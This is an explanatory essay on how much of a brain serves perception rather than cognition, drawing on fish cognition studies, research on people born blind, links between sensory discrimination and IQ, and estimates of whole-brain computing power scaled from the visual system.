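Triki and colleagues illustrate this by comparing chimpanzees with groupers, which are large reef fish. Chimpanzees recognise when they need help to pull in food with a string, choose a competent partner and let it out of a cage. Groupers recruit moray eels to hunt with them and choose the better partners. The social decisions look similar, but a grouper could never pull the string or unlock the cage. The chimpanzee needs far more brain tissue to carry out its decision, even if making the decision takes about the same amount.

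Reptiles live on land but have brains about as large as those of fish, so Triki and colleagues predict that reptiles use more of their brains for movement and have weaker cognitive abilities. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (2025) fits this prediction, since both species did worse than most mammals and birds. But the result fits equally well with the ordinary view that small brains limit cognition.

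*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (2025) instead attributes much of the difference in brain size between endotherms and ectotherms to body temperature. Sharks and their relatives, for example, have larger brains than ray-finned fish and tend to live in water about 3°C warmer. This explanation is about which animals can have a large brain, while Triki and colleagues ask what animals use it for, so they could both be right. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes a third explanation, that endotherms need more food and evolved a better ability to explore by simulating possibilities in their minds. In that case, more of the extra brain tissue would be cognitive.

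### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail made a bolder claim in the 1980s. Researchers had spent decades giving different animals learning tasks, expecting the closer relatives of humans to do better. But when one species did worse, they could not easily tell whether it was less intelligent or just saw the material less clearly, wanted the food less or found the response awkward. Macphail called such factors contextual variables.

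*Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) considers three possible reasons why nobody had firmly shown a difference in intelligence between nonhuman vertebrates. Researchers might have exaggerated the importance of contextual variables. Each species might have learning mechanisms suited to its own way of life, which would make comparison inappropriate. Or there might be no difference to find. Macphail found the evidence for the first two unconvincing and preferred the third, the null hypothesis. He considered humans the exception, perhaps only because they have a specialised ability to acquire language.

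If Macphail was right, fish, crows and monkeys are equally intelligent, so no neuron count could rank them by intelligence, whether or not it included perceptual neurons. Triki and colleagues, however, allow for differences in memory and in combining information. Like Macphail, they exclude sensory and motor differences, but from comparisons of brains rather than of test results.

The null hypothesis is hard to refute because a defender can always suggest another contextual variable. It is also hard to confirm, because failing to find a difference between six fish and four chimpanzees is weak evidence that the species are equal. *ManyFishes* (2025), which introduces a large collaboration on fish cognition, says that small samples from single species and a lack of standard tests have limited such comparisons.

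Reviewers still disagree about Macphail's hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts that they don't differ in kind but argues that they differ in degree, mainly in how much researchers have to adjust for contextual variables before a species succeeds. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* uses recent work on birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species. The *g* results for cleaner wrasse are also a problem for Macphail's hypothesis, because poor eyesight or low motivation should affect several tasks at once and make scores more correlated, not less.

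### Barton and Barrett's reply

Barton and Barrett agree with Triki and colleagues that the senses and movement explain much of the variation in brain size. But they disagree that fish and mammals could have similar amounts of cognition and differ mainly in sensing and movement. In their view, an animal's way of sensing and moving shapes what it can learn and how it knows it, so researchers can't separate these from cognition to find a common kind of intelligence. They see the attempt as a mistaken return to Macphail.

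In one experiment, researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of primate, and whether a species could predict the outcome depended partly on whether it had opposable thumbs. An account of cognition as separate from the body wouldn't obviously predict this. An animal apparently uses its own ability to make a movement when it interprets someone else's.

Human infants provide another example. In the A-not-B task, a baby finds a toy several times at place A, then watches an adult hide it at place B. Young babies often still reach for A, which psychologists have taken to mean that they lack a stable idea of the object. But a baby who fails can pass if an experimenter adds weights to the baby's arms at a certain point or stands the baby up. Barton and Barrett argue that these changes shouldn't affect the result if the test measures an idea stored in the brain.

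The infant result is not decisive enough to support the argument. A baby might know where the toy is but have a strong habit of reaching towards A, and changing how the arms feel could break the habit without changing the knowledge. In that case, knowledge and movement would be separate, and performance on the test would depend on both. The thumb result is harder to explain this way, because the animals only had to watch and choose.

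### Fodor, Barsalou and shared circuits

This dispute has a longer history in the study of the human mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished input systems from central thought. An input system, such as vision, works quickly and automatically and has little access to what else a person knows. People still see one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion as longer after measuring both and finding them equal. Central thought can draw on anything a person believes, as when a detective connects a train timetable with a muddy boot.

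Fodor's division would make it fairly straightforward to subtract input systems from a brain, because he expected them to have their own fixed places in it. But he counted language processing as an input system, along with the senses, so subtracting all input systems from a human brain would also remove much of its capacity for language.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed almost the opposite in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). He argued that thinking about a dog partly reactivates the brain states involved in seeing, hearing and touching dogs, and that concepts are built from these simulations. In a later experiment by Barsalou and colleagues, people were quicker to confirm that a blender is loud if they had just judged another sound than if they had just judged a taste. This suggests they used something like hearing to answer. Critics reply that the sensory activity could be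 a side effect of thinking about a blender rather than part of the thought.

Barton and Barrett side with the second tradition, since they hold that even quiet reflection uses the systems that guide action. Fish provide some evidence for this overlap. Triki and colleagues report that individual African cichlids with a larger optic tectum (the main visual centre of a fish's brain) did better on a test of self-control but worse on a test of flexibility. Subtracting the optic tectum as "visual" might therefore remove tissue that helps with one cognitive task but not another.

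If a fraction of the sensory tissue also does cognitive work, subtraction is imprecise but not meaningless. The weight *w* then lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and may differ between tasks. The hypothetical brains above show how much this matters, if *w* applies to everything in the last row of the earlier table.

| Weight *w* | Mammal or bird | Fish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
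| 0.5 | 5.75 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 0.63 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 2.9 |

The ratio changes more than threefold, but the mammal leads throughout, so an exact weight isn't needed if the question is only which brain has more capacity for cognition. But the order of Baidu's model and GLM-4.5 depended on whether *w* was above or below 0.56, so in a case like that even a moderate overlap could change the answer.

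Subtraction would be meaningless if the parts didn't simply add together, for example if an ability depended on sensory capacity multiplied by the capacity of everything else. Then no fixed share of the ability would belong to either part, just as no fixed share of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. But adding the two would also be wrong, so a critic can't use this view to defend total brain size as the better measure. Barton and Barrett don't try to, because they reject brain size and neuron counts as measures of intelligence altogether.

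There is little reason to think all sensory tissue is like this. Neurons that sharpen vision from good to excellent may add almost nothing to an animal's ability to count. Elephantfishes would be a good test because they have so much tissue for one sense. If that tissue also supports general cognition, they should do better than other fish on tasks that don't involve electric signals. Triki and colleagues would expect no large advantage, since they predict that we will mostly learn about energy-intensive sensory and motor systems from unusually large-brained aquatic animals, such as sharks and whales.

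### Working memory and the control of attention

Bshary, who co-wrote the fish challenge, has since helped find a possible cognitive difference between fish and mammals in working memory, the ability to hold information for a few seconds and use it to solve a problem. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* (Bonin, Manrique and Bshary, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this ability in wild-caught cleaner wrasse.

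In one experiment, food was hidden in four compartments, and a fish returned to the same starting point after visiting each. A fish that remembered where it had been would avoid empty compartments. The five fish tested chose no better than chance. In another experiment, 23 fish ate from one plate and then, 5 to 10 seconds later, had to choose the other plate to get more food. They chose correctly in 52.3% of 1,038 trials, which was not significantly above chance.

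A third experiment also used two plates. For some fish the second piece of food was behind the plate they had just used, and for others it was behind the new one. Both groups chose the new plate about 53% of the time. So the fish may have had a slight preference for the new plate, but they didn't learn to find the food by using what they had just seen.

The remaining experiment is harder to interpret. Fish took 8.5 seconds to eat four pieces of food in small plastic wells, compared with 3.3 seconds when the food was in plain view. They also returned more often to places they had already emptied. But food in a well is harder to see from the side, so the fish probably took some of the extra time because they had trouble finding the food, not because their memory failed.

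The results are suggestive, but the fish failed so completely that the tasks may not have measured their working memory. As Bonin and colleagues note, the fish could have solved the plate tasks through simple familiarity, without using working memory. Cleaner wrasse had succeeded on a similar task with delays of 2.5 to 15 minutes, so they can evidently tell a recently used plate from another. Perhaps they didn't find the short version worth solving. Bonin and colleagues also suggest that the fish may have settled for guessing. Some monkeys stop trying when guessing gets them food 50% of the time, but do better when it works only 11% to 13% of the time. Harder versions with more plates would show whether the same is true of cleaner wrasse.

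The fish also failed a harder hidden-object test, in which they had to update an object's location and avoid the A-not-B error. This failure is consistent with a lack of working memory, but if weights on a baby's arms can change the result of such a test, some feature of the setup might change it for a fish too.

In *Cognitive evolution in major vertebrate clades*, Bonin and colleagues propose that fish and perhaps other ectotherms can't voluntarily control their attention. A loud noise or a familiar client can capture a fish's attention, and learning can change what captures it. But the fish can't decide to bring a memory to mind or return to a task after a distraction. On this view, endotherms can do both, which would help explain why they have working memory and a *g* factor.

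Some support comes from experiments on waiting for a better reward. Human infants and other primates wait longer if they have something to distract them. Cleaner wrasse didn't benefit from distracting objects, perhaps because they couldn't return their attention to the task afterwards. This is indirect evidence, and nobody has tested voluntary attention in ectotherms directly.

Bonin and colleagues argue that even if fish lack such a basic ability, they can do well on other tests because practice can make up for limited cognitive power. A cleaner wrasse has up to 3,000 cleaning interactions a day, so its attention will sometimes land on the right feature by chance. The food that follows will make it more likely to notice that feature again. The cylinder task may not need voluntary attention either, because the food and the obstacle are in plain view and there is little to distract the fish.

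This would undermine the assumption that fish and endotherms have equivalent sets of cognitive abilities. Triki and colleagues assigned most of the gap to the senses and movement largely because they saw too little cognitive difference to explain it. If fish and endotherms differ greatly in attention control, some of the 8.5 units should move to the cognitive rows. Nobody knows how many, and those units might not be purely cognitive, since working memory in humans also seems to involve visual cortex. Bonin and colleagues suggest adding distractions to the tests that fish already pass. If the hypothesis is right, fish should then fall further behind mammals and birds, even when they can see and reach the food just as easily.

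## People born blind, and the link between sensing and test intelligence

If the senses take up a large share of a brain, an animal with less to sense might have more brain left for thinking. The forum post *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* argues that larger animals have larger brains mainly to process more sensory data, and that people might be able to trade some of their high-resolution sensory input for general cognitive power.

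The author concludes by elimination that the extra tissue in a blue whale's huge brain must serve the senses, because the whale has hardly any limbs to control and a thicker skull would protect it more efficiently than spare brain tissue. This leaves out other possibilities, such as one commenter's suggestion that whales need large brains to learn where food is in a vast, three-dimensional ocean. The author also took the elephant's large cerebellum as a sign of its strong sense of smell, mistakenly believing that the human cerebellum handles smell, and later acknowledged the error.

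Another commenter objected more directly that blind people should then be more intelligent. If intelligence depended simply on how much sensory data the brain has to handle, the effect should be huge.

Vision takes up about 20% to 30% of the human cortex. If all of that tissue became available for other work in people born blind, their non-visual cortex would in effect grow by 25% to 43%. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of brain volume and IQ and found a correlation of 0.24. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10%, so extending that trend would give people born blind an advantage of about 9 to 15 IQ points. This is only a crude benchmark, because it assumes that larger brains cause higher scores, that the trend continues far outside the normal range, and that visual cortex is as useful for reasoning as any other tissue.

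### What visual cortex does without sight

In people blind from birth, V1 never receives normal signals from the eyes, but it is still connected to the rest of the brain. Most evidence about what it does comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

Amedi, Raz and colleagues (2003), in *Early 'visual' cortex activation correlates with superior verbal memory performance*, scanned ten people blind from birth and seven blindfolded sighted people. The participants had learned lists of abstract words a week earlier, and they silently recalled them in the scanner. Much of the visual cortex, including V1, became active in the blind group, although there was nothing to hear or touch. The sighted group showed no such activity.

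The blind participants also had better memories. Six months later they recognised 80% of the words, compared with 69% for the sighted group. On a standard test of verbal memory they scored about 1.4 standard deviations above the general population, and those with more V1 activity during recall scored higher (*r* = 0.81 for immediate memory). V1 activity had no significant correlation with total IQ, which seems to count against the sensory trade. But with ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

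*Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) describes two experiments designed to rule out the possibility that blind people simply use visual cortex whenever a task is hard. In the first, ten blind people, nine of them blind from birth, and 22 sighted people listened to short stories and to speech played backwards, and answered questions about each. In the second, 11 people blind from birth and 17 sighted people heard sentences, lists of words, grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, lists of nonsense words, or backward speech, then said whether a particular item had been in what they heard.

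In the blind group, parts of the left visual cortex were more active for sentences than for backward speech. If these areas were responding to effort, they should have been least active for ordinary sentences, which were the easiest material to remember. They also responded to grammar and word meaning, much as the usual language areas do. But the blind participants did not do reliably better than the sighted ones in either experiment, so the extra active tissue brought no measurable benefit on these tasks.

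Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues ran a similar test with arithmetic in *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking* (2016). Seventeen people blind from birth and 19 sighted people listened to pairs of equations, such as 7 − 2 = *x* and 5 − 3 = *x*, and judged whether *x* was the same in both. For comparison, they also judged whether pairs of sentences had the same meaning. Both groups used the intraparietal sulcus, a parietal area that normally handles number. Only the blind group also used part of the visual cortex, which became more active as the equations got harder. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the blind people who did best had more activity there, but the blind group as a whole did no better than the sighted volunteers.

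*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes many other visual areas that seem to keep their usual job but use another sense. For example, an area that responds to visible motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. This is closer to the view of the forum post's author, who answered the objection by saying that blind people's visual areas probably turn to other senses and leave higher-level thinking unchanged. The results for language and arithmetic suggest that this is only part of what happens.

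The age at which people lose their sight also matters. A second study, *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011), compared people blind from birth with people who lost their sight later. Only those blind from birth had visual areas that responded more to sentences than to backward speech.

### Does the activity matter?

To find out whether blind people's visual cortex contributes to these tasks, researchers have disrupted it with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head interferes with the brain tissue underneath. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, Amedi, Floel and colleagues asked blind people to produce a verb that went with a noun. Repeated pulses over the back of the brain made their answers less accurate. In an earlier experiment, similar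 stimulation doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) are not convinced by these experiments. Repeated pulses affect areas beyond the one under the coil, so disruption in those other areas may have caused the errors. They also find it suspicious that stimulating the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the area that controls the reading hand and processes sensation from it. If touch still depends mainly on touch areas, disrupting them should impair Braille reading more.

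Evidence from brain damage doesn't depend on where a magnetic pulse spreads. Bedny and colleagues cite the case of a woman, blind from early in life, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. The case makes it more likely that those areas were doing something useful, but strokes often also damage the connections between other areas. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* still describes it as an open question whether the early visual areas of blind adults matter for processing meaning.

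Makin and Krakauer argue more broadly that the cortex never takes on truly new functions, even in early childhood. In their view, visual cortex in sighted people already receives some signals from touch, hearing and other parts of the brain. Blindness strengthens those signals, but the area keeps doing the kind of processing it was built for. For instance, sighted people who learned to read Braille by touch also activated the "visual" area for written words. Makin and Krakauer think the studies of language, number and memory have too many possible confounds to show that V1 does high-level thinking.

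Some of Kanjlia's evidence fits this view. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) compares 25 blind and 43 sighted people at rest. In blind people, activity in the visual area used for arithmetic rises and falls together with activity in frontal areas for arithmetic, and the visual area used for language does the same with frontal areas for language. Sighted people had a weaker version of the same pattern, so the connections probably exist before blindness strengthens them.

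But even if the connections already existed, the functions may not have. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's strict criteria for reorganisation, yet doubt that stronger signals alone can explain why some visual areas respond to one kind of task and become more active as that task gets harder.

This disagreement affects how to treat visual cortex in sighted people. If it takes on new functions only in blindness, then the blind brain shows what the tissue could have done, and subtracting it from a sighted brain may still be right. If blindness only strengthens existing functions, then visual cortex may also do some non-visual work in sighted people, and the weight *w* should be below 1. The scans support a weight near 1 for arithmetic and spoken language, since Kanjlia found that sighted people's visual cortex responded to neither.

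### How blind and sighted people score

*Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* (Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis, 2020) has the best comparison of general ability in these studies. In it, 64 blind and 96 sighted children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria took parts of a standard children's intelligence test. The working memory part asked them to repeat numbers forwards or backwards and to put mixed letters and numbers in order. The verbal part asked them to define words, say what things have in common and answer questions about everyday problems.

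The table includes two arithmetic tests that Kanjlia gave to 24 adults blind from birth and 15 sighted adults. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. It is positive when the blind group did better.

| Test | Blind | Sighted | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children (IQ scale) | 118.6 | 104.8 | +1.02 |
| Verbal comprehension, children (IQ scale) | 83.0 | 95.5 | −1.11 |
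| Average of the two, children | 100.8 | 100.2 | +0.06 |
| Subtraction, adults (% correct) | 67.4 | 59.8 | +0.30 |
| Division, adults (% correct) | 30.2 | 33.4 | −0.20 |

The blind children had much better working memory and much lower verbal comprehension. These differences almost exactly cancel out, though that depends partly on how we combine them. If each of the five subtests counts equally (two for working memory and three for verbal comprehension), the blind children score about 2 points lower. Either way, the results don't show the 9 to 15 point difference from the rough calculation. The two arithmetic differences are small, but with only 39 people, the true difference for subtraction could be from about −0.35 to +0.95.

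Blind people can have low verbal comprehension scores without being poor at language in general. *Enhanced verbal abilities in the congenitally blind* (Occelli, Lacey and colleagues, 2017) found that blind adults did better than sighted adults of similar age and education on every verbal task, while the two groups did not differ significantly on spatial tasks. Other researchers have found that people born blind recognise words faster and understand complicated sentences better than sighted people. The children's test relied more on vocabulary and general knowledge, which are easier to pick up for people who can read print and watch the world.

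The memory advantage also seems fairly specific. Arcos, Harhen and colleagues (2022), in *Superior Verbal but Not Nonverbal Memory in Congenital Blindness*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people. The blind group remembered longer lists of letters, even when they had to check a calculation after each letter. When they had to judge whether two sequences matched, their advantage was larger with letters than with meaningless sounds. If the freed cortex had increased memory in general, we would expect similar gains for both.

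### Other explanations for the scores

Practice could explain much of the memory advantage. A blind person can't glance at a written list or look around for lost keys, so they have to remember more in everyday life. Arcos and colleagues point out that simultaneous interpreters have better working memory for language but not for spatial layouts, and they are presumably not using spare visual cortex. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes a similar ambiguity with complicated sentences, which blind people may understand better because they have extra cortex for language, or because they rely more on words and less on visual cues.

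Better working memory also does not necessarily raise general intelligence, although the two are correlated in the population. Rindermann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which training raised scores on one kind of working memory task by 0.62 standard deviations but raised fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) by only 0.16.

The selection of blind participants can bias results in either direction. Some conditions that cause blindness, such as very premature birth, can also affect the rest of the brain, which would lower the blind group's average score. Researchers therefore usually exclude blind people with other neurological or cognitive problems. This makes the groups easier to compare but may leave an unusually healthy or successful sample. In the study by Arcos and colleagues, half of the blind participants had Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited eye disease. The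 researchers recruited at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind, and the blind participants averaged 16 years of education.

The children in Rindermann and colleagues' study went to special schools or classes, where teachers may train memory more and children may have less to read. Their working memory advantage was 1.67 standard deviations in South Africa and 0.40 in Austria. Blindness should free about the same amount of cortex in both countries, so at least part of the difference probably comes from teaching or from who took part. Some of the children also had a little sight or had lost their sight after birth.

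Perhaps the biggest problem is that the tests leave out visual puzzles and timed tasks with symbols on paper. Intelligence tests normally include these, but researchers can't give them to blind people in the usual form. The average of working memory and verbal comprehension is therefore not a full IQ score. It is also a poor measure of *g*, because the two scores were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.22). Leaving out visual items makes the test fairer to blind people, but it also removes the tasks on which losing sight would lower their scores most.

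Together, the scores suggest that freeing visual cortex does not automatically produce a large gain in general intelligence, but they can't rule out a gain of a few points.

### Losing sight in one lifetime and evolving without it

A commenter on the forum post partly defended the sensory trade, arguing that it concerns a brain that evolved without vision over many generations but stayed the same size. A blind person's brain evolved for vision and then developed without it.

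The distinction is reasonable, because a developing brain can only do so much with unused tissue. Growing up blind wouldn't necessarily turn V1's small, sparsely connected neurons into the kind found in the temporal or prefrontal cortex, whereas evolution could change their size, number and wiring.

But evolution without vision might not produce a more intelligent animal either. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that no longer needs visual cortex may do better with a smaller brain. Mexican cavefish, whose ancestors lost their eyes after moving into dark caves, have a smaller optic tectum than their sighted relatives. The forum post's author also expects other senses to expand to compensate. The proposed boost would occur only if the brain stayed the same size while the tissue devoted to sensing as a whole shrank.

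Another commenter thinks the amount of sensory data may matter less than the problem an animal has to solve. A blind person still has to navigate a complicated three-dimensional world, and working out its layout from sound and touch might take as much processing as seeing it. If so, removing one sense wouldn't free much capacity.

### Sensory discrimination and *g*

By contrast, sighted people who are better at telling similar sensations apart also seem to do better on intelligence tests, on average.

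The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, in the paper that introduced *g*. Spearman had schoolchildren judge small differences in pitch, brightness and weight, and compared the results with ratings of how bright the children were. In one village school the average correlation between a discrimination test and a rating was only 0.38. But each measure was noisy, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. Spearman corrected for this by dividing by the square root of two other averages, the correlation among the ratings (0.55) and the correlation among the discrimination tests (0.25):

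$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.02$$

Spearman concluded that general discrimination and general intelligence were essentially the same, but his calculation is fragile. It gave a correlation above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and it used data from only about two dozen children. If the correlation among the discrimination tests had been 0.35 instead of 0.25, the result would have been 0.87.

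A century later, Deary and colleagues (2004) tested the claim on a similar group of schoolchildren. They used a statistical model to estimate one factor from the intelligence tests and another from the discrimination tests, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two. They also reanalysed a larger dataset from other researchers and found a correlation of 0.68.

These high correlations are between *g* and whatever the different discrimination tests have in common. Good eyesight or a good ear alone is a weak guide to a person's intelligence, since single tests of pitch or colour discrimination correlated with *g* at only about 0.2 to 0.3 in the larger dataset. Pitch, brightness and weight discrimination depend on different sensory areas, so what the tests share is unlikely to come from the visual cortex or any other area that serves a single sense.

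### Motion perception and IQ

Melnick and colleagues (2013) found an unusually strong link between intelligence test scores and a single visual task. People watched striped patterns drift left or right for a fraction of a second, and the researchers measured how long each person needed to see a pattern to tell its direction. Most people find judging the direction harder when the pattern is large. The usual explanation is that the visual system suppresses large areas of uniform motion, which tend to be background.

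People with higher IQs were quicker with small patterns, but their performance fell more as the patterns got bigger. Melnick and colleagues combined the two effects into a suppression index, the logarithm of the time needed for a large pattern minus the logarithm of the time needed for a small one. The index correlated with IQ at 0.64 in a first group of 12 people and 0.71 in a second group of 53. They suggested that perception and intelligence both depend on how quickly the brain processes relevant information and how well it suppresses the rest.

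Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018) repeated the motion test with 50 people and found a correlation of 0.43. This supports the link but makes it look much weaker. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in IQ, compared with about 50% for a correlation of 0.71. The samples are small enough that both results could reflect the same underlying correlation, perhaps between 0.5 and 0.6.

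The link may also be specific to motion. Cook and colleagues (2016) reported an even higher correlation, 0.87, between IQ and how strongly a surrounding pattern affected the apparent contrast of a central one. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza used a different contrast task and found a correlation of −0.09. The different task may explain some of the gap, but if suppression throughout the visual system limited intelligence, we would expect to find the link even with a moderately different measure of suppression.

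### Why the correlation doesn't settle what to count

These results concern how well people perceive, not how much perceptual tissue they have. Someone could have a large visual cortex and poor discrimination, or the reverse, so the results don't by themselves give a reason to count visual cortex when comparing intelligence.

The correlation could also have a common cause outside the sensory areas. Discrimination tests are repetitive, and a person has to understand the instructions, stay alert and remember the first tone long enough to compare it with the second. Someone who does these things well will do better on both discrimination tests and intelligence tests. General features of the brain, such as how reliably its neurons signal, could have the same effect. In that case visual tasks would predict *g* because the visual cortex shares those features with the rest of the brain, even if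 it contributed nothing to reasoning.

Melnick and colleagues' result is especially hard to explain by how much perceptual capacity people have. People with higher IQs were relatively worse at seeing large patterns move, but extra capacity for processing motion should help with patterns of every size.

If *g* depended on the visual cortex processing visual input, people born blind should score much lower than sighted people on tests they can take without sight. They do score lower on vocabulary and general knowledge, but about the same on arithmetic and higher on working memory. This suggests that arithmetic and working memory do not require vision. They may still require the visual cortex, much of which remains active in blind people.

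To separate tissue from function, researchers would need to see how damage to the tissue affects intelligence. Another commenter on the forum post cites a 2021 brain lesion study by Protzko and Colom as showing that no single region is a bottleneck for intelligence. If that's right, damage to visual cortex should have little effect on *g*, but so should damage to many other areas. The finding therefore wouldn't justify subtracting only visual cortex.

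## Estimating whole-brain computing power from the visual system

Engineers have been building machines that see for decades, so the visual system is one of the few parts of the brain whose work we can compare with a machine's. Some researchers have used it to estimate how much computing power would match an entire human brain. They find a machine that does the same job as a piece of the visual system, measure its FLOP/s, and divide by the fraction of the brain that this piece represents:

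$$F_{\text{brain}} = \frac{F_{\text{machine}}}{s}$$

If a machine needs 10¹² FLOP/s to replace 1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This method scales up from perception instead of subtracting it, but the result still depends heavily on the perceptual share *s*, since halving *s* doubles the estimate. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per neuron or per gram, as the part the machine replaces.

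### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998), about a million fibres carry the retina's output to the brain, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina should take 1 million × 10 × 100, or 1 billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

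The weakest step in the estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), an earlier version from the 1980s scaled by number of neurons instead of volume and came to 10 trillion. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 1 trillion. The volumes are also uncertain. By another measurement of the retina, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large, which would reduce the 1998 estimate to 4 trillion.

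### Carlsmith's estimates

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined this approach, which he calls the functional method, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

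Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run two of them for a million output cells, one based on salamander retinas and one on primate retinas. To scale these estimates up to the whole brain, he multiplied them by factors ranging from 1,000 (the low end for neuron counts) to 1 million (the high end for synapses).

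| Basis for the retina | Operations per second, retina | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Network trained on salamander cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Network trained on primate cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest, partly because the networks perform a different task from Moravec's programs. His programs extract useful information from an image, whereas the networks are designed to reproduce the exact signals of individual cells, including details that may not matter to the animal. Carlsmith suspects that the networks use more computation than the retina's task requires. He notes that an ordinary image model can process a much larger picture with about as many FLOP/s as the salamander network needs for 2,500 cells.

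For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among its top five predictions about 95% of the time, which is roughly human level. The network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith then had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of labelling. He also had to guess how much more computation a model would need to label images as well as people do under all conditions, since image models often fail on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. He assumed that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons.

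| | Share of visual cortex used for labelling | Extra computation needed | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He acknowledges that these inputs are rough and says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. He also doubts that the share has a true value, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

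Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than his main one because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and today's models may fall well short of what they are supposed to match. His main method counts the signals passing through the brain's synapses and allows some computation for each. It gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and overall he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He treats the visual cortex estimates only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

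### V1 and CoAtNet-7

A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, pairs V1 with CoAtNet-7, an image model from 2021. CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, or 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The author gives V1 280 million neurons, about 0.3% of the brain's total, so the whole brain comes to

$$\frac{2.6 \times 10^{12} \times 10}{0.003} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

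The post gives 8 × 10¹⁵ because it uses the unrounded share. V1 also takes up about 1% of the brain's volume, and using that share gives 2.6 × 10¹⁵ instead. The table changes only the share, not the machine.

| Part of the brain matched with CoAtNet-7 | Share of brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the visual cortex, by neurons (Carlsmith's middle case) | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
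| V1, by neurons | 0.3% | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1, by volume | 1% | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1, by neurons, at the top of Carlsmith's range | 3% | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| A visual share of 30%, as an illustration | 30% | 8.7 × 10¹³ |

Using a visual share of 30% instead of V1's share of neurons lowers the estimated computing power needed to match the whole brain by a factor of 100, even though the machine and the brain are the same.

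The 30% figure is also close to the upper estimate for vision's share of the human cortex, not of the whole brain. The cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so 30% of the cortex is about 6% of the brain's neurons. Using 6% would give a whole-brain estimate of about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The cortex makes up about 82% of the brain's mass, so the same tissue is about 25% of the brain by mass, and using 25% would give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

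### Which share does the task justify?

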